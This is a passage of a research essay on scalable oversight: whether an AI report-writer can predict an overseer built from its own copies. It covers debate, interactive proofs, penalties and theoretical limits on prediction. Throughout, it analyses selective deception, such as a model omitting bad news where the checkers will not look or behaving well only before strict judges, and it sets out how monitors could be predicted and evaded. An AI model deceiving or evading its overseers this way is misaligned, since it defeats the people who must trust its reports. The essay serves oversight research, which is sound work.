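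A model may not need to know much about the overseer either. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model check users' answers to one-digit additions and rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, with a reward that depended on how suggestible the simulated judge was. A short label in the prompt described the judge. After training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers under a label for a strict judge not seen in training, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The rate rose as the labels described more lenient judges. However, the model did not learn this pattern in three of nine training runs, and the labels gave it information that a real system would have to infer. Harris and colleagues want to use this sensitivity to get better behaviour by describing an ideal judge, but it would also let a model behave well only in front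 of strict judges.

Theoretical work also gives some reason to expect the dishonest policy. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor some capable agents over others may still produce the simulator. However, they assume that agents make the best possible use of what they know, and they ignore how much computation this takes. The copies argument is that a system may be unable to learn an assisted overseer's mistakes, in which case the first result would not apply. A penalty on time or complexity is meant to address the second result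 by making training favor honest agents over simulators.

Complexity may make selective deception less likely. A writer that tells the truth in ninety cases and deceives in ten needs a way to answer honestly and a way to recognise the ten. If training never rewards a false report, a preference for simple models favours a writer that is always honest. But enough false approvals in the training data can make up for the extra bits needed to specify a predictor of the overseer, as labelling errors do in Christiano's accounting. The case for a rough model is therefore strongest when the overseer already makes mistakes in training, and copies that prevent those mistakes would help even if the writer could predict the copies well.

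### What would defeat the case

Selective deception fails if the writer cannot predict when the overseer will err. If only 85% of the marked reports passed, each would lose 0.5 on average at L = 9. If the writer could not predict the overseer's errors at all, false reports would pass 30% of the time and lose 6 on average.

The kind of mistakes the overseer makes therefore matters a great deal. A writer can learn that the copies never open the correspondence folder, but not the outcome of random choices they make after it has finished. If such choices give every false report at least a 10% chance of being discovered, the probability of passing is at most 0.9, and the writer gains nothing at L = 9 however well it knows the panel. Judges that are merely unreliable do not guarantee this. The AI judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?* was often inconsistent from run to run, but a selective writer could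 look for cases where it is consistently wrong.

The other remedy is a larger penalty. When a false report passes with probability p, deterrence needs L to be greater than pG/(1 − p). That is 19 for the marked cases, and 99 for a writer that is right 99% of the time. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a general method of finding a check with any chance of exposing bad behaviour and setting the penalty in inverse proportion to that chance. He takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In Saunders's example, an agent writes an essay using a large library, and an overseer who can read only a few of the books looks for plagiarism. A random sample of books will rarely include the source, but a large enough penalty still deters copying.

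Saunders describes several problems with his own proposal. The overseer has to estimate the chance of detection, although he thinks a lower bound would be enough. An agent that is unsure whether it is breaking a rule may also become too cautious. For example, it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because it could accidentally duplicate one of the many books on Shakespeare. It may also prefer actions whose faults, if they have any, would be hard to find.

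Large penalties are also hard to train with. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. He and colleagues show that when a group contains only two different rewards, this division removes the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of seven honest reports and one false report that the overseer catches, the false report receives −2.6 whether L is 0.2 or 9,000. If the overseer had missed it, it would have received +2.6, so the effective threshold in groups like these is 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. Leaving out the division restores the effect of the penalty's size, but very large penalties then make training unstable. He and colleagues dealt with this by gradually scaling down all the rewards at strict targets, which doesn't change the threshold.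 They trained only up to a target of 0.9, which is equivalent to L = 9.

False accusations set a further limit. Suppose the overseer catches a false report with probability d and wrongly accuses an honest one with probability f, at the same cost L. Honesty is then worth −fL, and the penalty deters only if

L > (1 − d)G / (d − f).

For the marked cases, d is 0.05. Without false accusations, a penalty just above 19 is enough, but if the overseer wrongly accuses 4% of honest reports, the penalty has to exceed 95. At 5% no penalty works, because the overseer accuses honest reports as often as it catches the false ones the writer chooses to submit.

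## The case that good checks hold even against a system that predicts them

If false reports almost never pass a check, their writer gains almost nothing by knowing exactly how the check works. Cryptographers design systems to withstand adversaries with this kind of knowledge. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can quickly replace a stolen key, but a system that relies on a secret design is permanently insecure once the design leaks.

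Under Kerckhoffs's rule, the developer would assume that the writer knows the overseer's whole procedure and would keep only a few random choices secret, rather than count on the copies being hard to simulate.

### A check that works on a prover who knows it

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. The prover knows the verifier's program and may be trying to convince it of something false. The proof is sound if the verifier has only a small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does.

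The sum-check protocol is a good example. Suppose a prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 0 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a line in x. The true line is 4x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover needs them to add up to 11, so it sends a false line, such as 5x + 3.
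2. The verifier confirms that 3 + 8 = 11 and draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The false line gives 38 at that point and the true line gives 31, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 38.
3. The verifier asks for g(7, y) as a line in y. The true line is 17y + 7. The prover needs values that add up to 38, so it sends 24y + 7.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say 50, and computes g(7, 50) itself. The answer is 49, but the prover's line gives 96, so the verifier rejects the claim.

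Two different lines cross at most once, so each draw lets the prover escape detection with a probability of at most 1/101. The false total passes less than 2% of the time, whatever the prover does. Adding four numbers directly would be easier, but a similar formula with 100 variables has 2^100 cases, and the verifier would need only 100 rounds.

The prover must not know a draw before it commits to a line. If it knew that the first number would be 7, it could send 35x + 89. This line's values at 0 and 1 also add up to 11, and its value at 7 is the true one, 31. From then on the prover could answer honestly, and the verifier would accept the false total.

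In the sum-check protocol, the verifier can reveal each draw as soon as it makes it. Other protocols use private coins, which the prover never sees. Suppose a prover claims that two socks differ in color, and the verifier is color-blind. The verifier tosses a coin behind its back, swaps the socks or leaves them, and asks which it did. If the socks are the same color, the prover can only guess, but it would always be right if it could see the coin. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that such secrecy adds little power. Any interactive proof with private coins can be converted, by adding two rounds, into one with public coins, where the verifier reveals each toss immediately. Their conversion allows the honest prover unlimited computation, so it may not be practical for an AI system.

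For the accounts report, this suggests that the ten copies could publish how they choose folders, and even which folders they have already opened, as long as they draw the next folder only after the writer has answered.

### From formulas to human judgment

The sum-check verifier can evaluate the formula g at 7 and 50, although the original question only involved 0 and 1. Human judgment has no such formula. A reviewer can say whether a clause lets the buyer return the goods, but there is no clause "at the point 7" to ask about. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. They cite a proof that no interactive proof system can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them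 all.

Debate gets around this by adding a second prover. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a debate with an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. In one of their examples, the debaters count the primes below a large number x. Alice, the first debater, states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

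This judge makes no random choices. Even if Alice can perfectly predict both the judge and Bob, she loses if her total is wrong, because every way of defending it leads to a false claim about a single number. But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, but a copy of Alice can compute no more than she can.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

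Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe what happened when people played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this the obfuscated argument problem. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore no prime factors at all. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably identify the false claim could factor the number by repeating the question with different values of X.

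Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct long arguments with a hard-to-find false step for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats the step many times. The debater doesn't need a model of the judge to do this. If one step in a thousand is false and the judge checks 50 at random, the argument passes 95% of the time. Making the overseer harder to simulate doesn't help, because the overseer can't find the false step either.

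Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false.

### Theorems for debaters with limited computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out every step. The second debater points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task.

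The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human judgment on any question. Honesty still wins, so the theorem is a counterexample to the idea that an overseer must be unpredictable. The theorem also assumes that the whole argument is short enough to write out in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument written out this way can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the AI could follow a short version of it.

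When human judgments vary, the theorem requires a further condition. If the probabilities of the individual judgments change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². For example, Alice might exclude a study of caffeine and learning from a review, and estimate that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with her estimate. With the constants in the published protocol, the sample would be about 20 million judgments even at K = 1, though constants in such proofs are often far larger than what is needed in practice.

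*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate protocol that allows arguments nobody writes out in full. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice can't reliably find a large error in his estimates, so an obfuscated argument gains her little.

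The guarantee that an honest Alice can win applies only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

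The proof reverses the usual worry about prediction, because Bob has to adapt to Alice. It shows that for any fixed strategy of hers, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find such a Bob in some other way. His computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

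A successor protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives Bob a simpler task. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must be false examples, so a random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, Bob would have objected that a single false one could change the result.

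Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the 66 papers. Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds and ρ = 4, this minimum is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions raise it to 99%. This holds even if Bob doesn't know which subclaims are false and Alice knows exactly how likely he is to pick each one. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

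They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The claim that no document lets the buyer return the goods is as sensitive as possible because a single letter among the 3,000 documents can overturn it, so ρ is 3,000. A checker then needs at least 2,400 judgments to be right at least 90% of the time, whatever the documents contain. The ten copies can make that many judgments themselves and show the human only the letter, but they could not do this for an argument with billions of steps.

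### Separate answers that have to agree

Debate needs an honest opponent, and ten copies of a dishonest writer may not include one. An overseer can instead question copies separately and compare their answers. Complexity theorists study this as a multi-prover interactive proof (MIP), in which the provers can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. Copies with the same weights are in much the same position.

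Suppose two provers claim that a map can be colored with three colors so that no neighboring countries share a color. The verifier picks a border at random, asks one prover for the colors of both countries, and asks the other for the color of just one of them. The first prover's two colors must differ, and the second prover's answer must match the first's. If the claim is false, the second prover's answers give some pair of neighbors the same color. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to give at least one of the two countries a different color than the second prover would, and there is at least a 50% chance that the verifier asked the second prover about that country. With 100 borders, each test catches the lie with probability at least 1/200, and a thousand tests catch it more than 99% of the time. A single prover that saw both questions could make its answers match.

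Multi-prover proofs can settle questions harder than those in PSPACE, including some whose solutions are exponentially long. Like the sum-check protocol, the general result relies on algebra that doesn't work for human judgment. Chen and colleagues instead restrict the task, and need only one untrusted prover. They assume the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments behind it change, so a false result requires more than that fraction to be false. If ε is 5%, sixty random checks find at least one false judgment about 95% of the time.

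*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work such checks take by using the developer's control over the model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. For the same kind of robust task, this protects against a prover with unlimited computation. In a test with an image classifier in place of human judgment, the verifier needed about 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The protection fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the developer does not restore, as an agent that can write files or send messages might.

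Christiano and colleagues proposed a training penalty for inconsistent answers about different scenes, which applies the same pressure. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to "look consistent" without translating honestly. In the map example, the verifier checks that the answers are consistent and that neighbors have different colors, and no consistent coloring can pass the second check everywhere if the claim is false. A writer that denies that any side letter exists could give consistent answers about the profit, the buyer and the cash expected in January. To expose the lie, the overseer needs to ask a question whose answer it can check against other evidence, such as a bank record of a refund.

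### Judgments that are not proofs

The main objection to this position is that most judgments about real work are not proofs. The theorems on debate count the claim at the end of the chain as true if the judge says it is. If the human misreads a return clause as routine wording, a debate that ends at that clause rewards the wrong side, even though the theorem still holds. A writer that can predict such misreadings can steer the argument towards them, because it chooses how to break its claim into parts.

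Tolerating some errors by the judge gives limited protection. Of the 66 papers discussed earlier, 17 are false examples. If the judge misses a random tenth of false examples, Bob's chance of catching Alice on a single pick falls from 26% to 23%. But if Alice can choose 17 papers with a kind of flaw the judge always misses, his chance is zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate can work when the judge is wrong on some subset of questions. The forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. The case for a rough model of the overseer therefore still applies wherever the judge makes mistakes that the writer can recognise.

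One reply is to seek guarantees for parts of a task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and leave debate for less precise subclaims. Knowing how Lean works doesn't help anyone make it accept a false theorem. In the accounts case, a program can check that the invoices add up and that every delivery has an invoice. A reader still has to interpret the side letter, and deciding whether the profit is "secure" requires a judgment about the buyer.

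Dividing the task helps because the writer has fewer places to mislead, and the human can spend more time on them. But someone still has to decide what the program checks. A proof that the invoices add up doesn't cover returns, and a writer that knows this can keep every figure correct and still leave out the letter.

The remaining errors may be acceptable if none of them can do much harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists this as one of four claims that a developer would have to defend. The other three are that the system has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, and that it stays that way after release. The paper's example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research with false results. A research program can survive a few false results if later experiments expose them. The accounts report has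 less room for error, because a single omitted letter can wipe out the year's profit.

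## What theorems about prediction rule out

To leave the letter out undetected, the writer must predict where the human, the copies and their programs will not look. Christiano argued that the writer cannot make this prediction by simulating the copies. Mathematicians have proved several limits on what one computation can predict about another, and these support part of his argument. But most of these limits concern exact prediction in every case, and a writer that omits bad news only when it expects to succeed needs far less than that.

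### A program that defies its predictor

Suppose a program called Predict is meant to take the text of any other program and its input, and output the answer, "approve" or "reject", that the other program will give. A short construction shows that Predict must sometimes fail.

1. Write a program called Defy. A program can contain instructions for rebuilding its own text, so Defy can hand that text to Predict.
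2. Defy runs Predict on the text.
3. If Predict outputs "approve", Defy outputs "reject". If Predict outputs "reject", Defy outputs "approve".

Predict is wrong about Defy unless it gives no answer or answers too late for Defy to use. Suppose Defy rejects if it hasn't finished after a million steps. A version of Predict that takes two million steps can then be right, because it can simulate all million steps and find that Defy rejects. The proof that Predict can't give a correct answer in time is a diagonal argument, the method Alan Turing used in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

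The ten copies use Defy's method when they open the folder that the writer expects them to skip. They should not use it to decide the verdict, because the writer of an honest report expects approval, and an overseer that rejected the report just to prove the writer wrong would be useless.

### Who finishes calculating first

The philosopher Michael Scriven applied the same idea to people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a person who chooses rationally between two or more options and cares more about escaping prediction than about which option to take. The person also knows all the predictor's data and has time to work out what follows from it. If the data implied a particular choice, the person would discover this and choose something else, so the data must imply either a false prediction or none.

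One objection is that a person who defies predictions is still predictable, because they will do the opposite of what was predicted. Scriven replied that this excludes only one option, which reveals little when there are many. He added that the number of predictors a person can defy at once is at most one less than the number of options. An overseer that opens one of twenty folders could defy up to nineteen different predictions, but one that can only approve or reject could defy only one.

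Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument needs a hidden premise, which is that the predictor has enough time to finish predicting the person and the person has enough time to finish duplicating the prediction. Suppose the predictor has P steps and the person has A steps. If predicting the person takes more than A steps, the predictor needs P > A to finish. If duplicating the prediction takes more than P steps, the person needs A > P to finish. These inequalities can't both hold, so at least one of them fails to finish. The predictor is right if it finishes first, and has to guess if it doesn't finish.

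Lewis and Richardson accepted the weaker conclusion that for every predictor there is some person it cannot predict. They saw no reason to believe in a person whom no predictor could predict. Giving the person unlimited time does not support that stronger conclusion, because a predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might never finish.

The copies give the overseer an advantage in this contest. If the writer and the ten copies each have T steps, one copy that knows what the writer knew can repeat the writer's predictions while the other nine act on the result. The writer has too few steps to simulate all ten copies, so it can predict them only if it can reason about the equilibrium of the game instead.

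### What more computing time makes possible

The time hierarchy theorem applies the diagonal argument to computing time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965. The usual modern form compares two limits, T(n) and U(n), on the number of steps a program may take on an input of n bits. If U(n) grows faster than T(n) log T(n), and a machine can compute U(n) within U(n) steps, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable in about U(n) steps but not in T(n).

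The condition on U, called time-constructibility, lets a machine count its own steps and stop at the limit. Familiar limits such as n² and 2^n satisfy it. The theorem can fail for limits that don't. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that for some of these, even exponentially more time solves no new problems.

The proof adds a step limit to Defy. The resulting program reads its input as the text of another program, runs that other program on the same text for up to T steps, and outputs the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within T steps would therefore be wrong about its own text if it were used to solve the same problem. The logarithm accounts for the extra steps needed to run one program inside another on a standard theoretical machine.

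Suppose the writer has T steps and the overseer has k copies with T steps each, or kT in total. If k grows faster than log T, some computation of length kT cannot be done in T steps. A fixed panel of ten copies does not meet this condition. The theorem describes growth rather than particular sizes, but for scale, the base-2 logarithm of 10^15 steps is about 50. On other theoretical machines, k only has to exceed a constant, though that constant could be greater than ten.

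Even with enough copies, the computation without a shortcut might be one long chain of steps, which separate copies could not divide among themselves. Ten short runs of the same network are a special case in which some of the work can be avoided. A network spends most of its time multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying a 2 × 2 weight matrix to the lists from two copies at once therefore takes seven multiplications, while two separate runs would take eight. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the method handles eight copies with a third fewer multiplications, though it requires extra additions. This reduction is far too small to fit ten runs into one, but it shows that simulating k copies can take less than k times the work of simulating one.

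If all ten copies always reached the same verdict, a single run would predict the whole panel, which would save much more computation. The theorem does not rule this out, because it proves that some problem is hard but not that predicting this overseer's verdict is such a problem.

### Rare failures and typical cases

The time hierarchy theorem requires only that a faster program fail on some inputs, and those inputs can be rare. The writer could mispredict one report in a billion and still reliably deceive the overseer. Prediction would have to be hard in typical cases to protect the overseer.

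*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) contains a standard definition. A function f is α-hard on average if every efficient randomized program H satisfies

Pr[H(x) = f(x)] < 1 − α

for random inputs x of every sufficient length. A related definition requires H to miss even an approximate answer, one within a distance β of f(x), on at least a share α of inputs. With α = 0.01, a function can meet the first definition while a fast program gets 98% of inputs right.

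Ruling out selective deception requires a still stronger kind of hardness. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* treats errorless heuristics separately from heuristics that can make mistakes. An errorless heuristic may say "don't know", but any answer it does give is right. One that answered only 10% of the time would be little use for most purposes, but it would suit a writer that needs only a few safe cases. Stopping that writer would require the overseer's mistakes to be hard to predict in every group of cases the writer could pick out, which the time hierarchy theorem does not guarantee.

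### Training as work done in advance

The theorem also assumes a program of fixed length that starts each problem from scratch, but a trained network's weights contain the results of an enormous earlier computation. Complexity theorists model such help as advice, a string that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and they don't count the computation needed to find it. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) compares advice to culture and collective knowledge, which make it easier for people to solve problems. *Amplification and Derandomization Without Slowdown* (2015) points out that one can treat the search for good advice as preprocessing, or spread the computation it requires over many inputs. Developers do much the same when they train a network once and use it on millions of tasks.

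The diagonal argument still works if the advice is shorter than the input, because some input then contains an exact copy of the advice, which Defy can use to run its opponent correctly. But this simple proof doesn't work when the advice is a network's weights, because they are much longer than its input. Three thousand documents of 500 words each come to roughly 70 million bits, while a trillion weights at eight bits each come to 8 trillion bits, over 100,000 times as many.

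Advice that listed the overseer's verdict on every possible report would make prediction trivial, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of a report. Training has to find patterns instead, such as a tendency of the copies to skip the correspondence folder when the ledger looks tidy. Each verdict in training gives the writer the result of a computation of length kT that the writer didn't have to perform. If a million verdicts reveal a pattern, the writer can later apply it in a fraction of a single run. Only measurements can show how much of the overseer a real model captures this way.

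### The lunch order and the sealed envelope

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, used the diagonal argument to explain why people feel that their decisions are open until they make them. He assumed that a computer could simulate the decision process, and he counted a missed deadline as a "no". Under these assumptions, any general method of predicting such decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision. Lloyd concluded that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than making the decision.

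Lloyd also wrote that anyone predicting our decisions has to put in at least as much effort as we do "on average", but his proof doesn't establish this because it covers only some decisions. An appendix to the paper contains a good counterexample to the claim about averages. For years Lloyd and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would, because she could rely on what he had ordered before.

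Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objected that arguments about self-prediction do not rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob. She needs only "a bit more computational power" than he has. The time hierarchy theorem cannot be strengthened much, since a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. Alice must keep her prediction from Bob in case he defies it, but she can seal it in an envelope and show him afterwards that she was right.

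If Bob is a panel of ten copies, Alice needs a bit more than ten runs to simulate him exactly. Aaronson's point therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of exact simulation for a writer limited to one run. The difficulty disappears if the developer lets the writer think more than ten times as long, or if the writer is an agent that can start its own copies and run the review with them in advance.

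Rough prediction can take very little computation. Aaronson once wrote a program that let people type G or H in any order and guessed the next key from how similar sequences had continued earlier. It was right about 70% of the time because people are bad at being random, even though it had no model of how they choose.

### Limits that hold for any amount of computing power

The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits on prediction that do not depend on the predictor's speed or memory. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) defines an inference device by two functions of the universe's history. The setup function describes how someone has prepared the device, including the question it faces, and the conclusion function gives the device's yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup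 guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Wolpert's second theorem says that two devices cannot both infer each other if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Suppose the writer has to say whether the overseer will answer yes, and the overseer has to say whether the writer will answer no. If the overseer answers yes, the writer must answer yes to be right, which makes the overseer wrong. If the overseer answers no, the writer must answer no to be right, which also makes the overseer wrong.

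The theorem does not rule out one device predicting the other perfectly. The writer does not need the overseer to predict it in return, so the result does little to protect the overseer.

Even the limit on mutual prediction nearly disappears when predictions only need to be correct with high probability. Wolpert constructed two devices that meet the condition on setups and infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. In his example, the two devices have the same setup and give the same answer with probability close to 1. Copies of a network that usually reason alike resemble these devices.

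Accuracy is limited again if the devices' setups are statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Both can reach 1/2, for example, if each answers one question perfectly and guesses on the other. An overseer could make the setups independent by choosing its questions at random, but the bound still allows the writer to predict the overseer very accurately if the overseer predicts the writer poorly.

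Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that self-simulation is possible in principle. He assumed a universe whose evolution a computer can calculate, containing a computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. Some program makes that computer output the state of the whole universe at any chosen future moment, including the computer's own state. This suggests that a writer could in principle simulate copies that are simulating the writer, even if the simulations would seem to have to contain each other without end.

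A computer that simulates a universe containing itself always finishes after the moment it simulates. To finish by that moment, it would need to hold a complete description of itself and everything else in its memory, and that description would not fit. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer counts until the chosen moment, records its own state, and then works out what the rest of the universe was doing at that moment. Mutual simulation between the writer and the copies is therefore not paradoxical, but this kind of simulation would finish too late for the writer, which needs its answer before the review starts.

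### Learning from past verdicts

Lloyd's wife predicted him from observation, and a writer can try to predict the overseer the same way. Whether observation is enough depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. More precisely, given f(x) for a random x of n bits, any efficient program's chance of finding an input that produces the same output must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

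Suppose an efficient program turns a random seed into a long sequence, and an observer who knows the program sees the first half. If the observer could efficiently pick a seed almost evenly from all those that fit what it saw, it could run the program on that seed to produce a realistic second half. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that this kind of prediction, which they called universal extrapolation, can be done efficiently for every such program if and only if there are no one-way functions. If one-way functions do exist, some of these sequences look entirely random to every efficient observer.

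Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum studied a related problem in *Learning to Impersonate* (2006). Alice and Bob share a secret, and Eve watches them interact and tries to impersonate Bob. With unlimited computing power, Eve can learn to impersonate him after watching long enough. An efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

The writer has the same weights as the copies, so it resembles an Eve who already knows Bob's program. If one-way functions exist, the overseer can still hide which folders it will check. It could keep a random 128-bit key and use a cryptographic function to choose folders based on the key and the finished report. As long as the key stays secret, past choices will not help an efficient writer predict the next one. This works equally well with one copy or ten, because the unpredictability comes from the key.

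No key can make an accurate overseer's verdicts unpredictable. If the overseer catches 95% of false reports, a writer that always expects to be caught is right 95% of the time, and the developer wants it to expect this. Among the remaining 5%, the key hides only the reports that pass because the panel drew the wrong folder, not those that pass because of a regular mistake.

### Opponents who react to being predicted

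An overseer that adapts to the writer is harder to learn to predict. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001, in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, that in some repeated games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately. One example is a game in which the writer can leave out either of two facts and the overseer has time to check only one. The overseer wants to check the missing fact, the writer wants it to check the other, and each player's payoffs differ slightly from what the other expects.

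If the writer learned that the overseer checked each fact about half the time, it would always leave out whichever fact gave it a slightly higher payoff when omitted, because a perfectly rational player acts on even the smallest advantage. The overseer would notice and change how often it checked each fact, which would make the writer's prediction wrong. Foster and Young showed that with any method of learning, some player's predictions remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

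John Nachbar found a similar conflict in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). He considered players whose beliefs let them learn any opponent strategy in some varied set. In many games, the best response to such beliefs lies outside the set. A player who responds optimally can therefore use a strategy that an opponent with similar beliefs is not equipped to learn.

Of these results, Foster and Young's supports the copies argument most directly, because it covers approximate prediction and a back-and-forth like the one Christiano described. But it requires players to be exactly rational, and trained networks are at best almost rational. Foster and Young showed in 2003 that almost rational players who test their beliefs against recent play can come close to equilibrium most of the time. Also, if a developer freezes the overseer for a month, it stops adapting, so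 the writer can learn its habits during that time.

### The complexity results of 2026

The theorems on learning depend on whether one-way functions exist, and the AI-found complexity results of 2026 do not settle that. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two long-standing hypotheses with a proof that originated with an internal Anthropic model. One hypothesis was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The new bound is n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps, before allowing for the new method's overhead. One-way functions need a much larger gap between the difficulty of computing a function and that of reversing it. The time hierarchy theorem does not rely on either hypothesis.

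The refutation is still a reason for caution about the copies argument. Many researchers had treated the old bounds as the least computation that could solve two natural problems, and had built other results on them. The belief that no shortcut exists for predicting a panel of copies has had far less scrutiny.

| Result | Main assumptions | Exact or approximate | Bearing on the assisted overseer |
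|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | The program can run its predictor in time | Exact | The copies can defy a prediction of where they will look |
| Scriven | The chooser wants to escape prediction, knows the predictor's data and has time to use it | Exact | Fits the choice of folders better than the verdict |
| Lewis and Richardson | Predictor and avoider both have limited time | Exact | Ten copies can out-calculate a writer with one run |
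| Time hierarchy theorem | The longer limit is time-constructible and grows faster than T log T; no long advice | Exact, in the worst case | Some computation of length kT has no shortcut, but the verdict may have one |
| Lloyd | A computer can simulate the decision, which has a deadline | Exact, for some decisions | Habits can still make most verdicts easy to predict |
| Wolpert on two devices | Any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other | Exact; an approximate limit needs independent setups | The writer may predict the overseer if the reverse fails |
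| Wolpert on self-simulation | A computable universe and a computer with unlimited memory | Exact | Mutual simulation is possible, but self-simulation finishes late |
| Impagliazzo and Levin; Naor and Rothblum | Efficient processes and observers; unpredictability requires one-way functions | Approximate | A short secret can hide where the overseer looks, even without copies |
| Foster and Young | Perfect rationality, uncertain payoffs, repeated play | Approximate | The writer may never learn to predict an overseer that keeps adapting |
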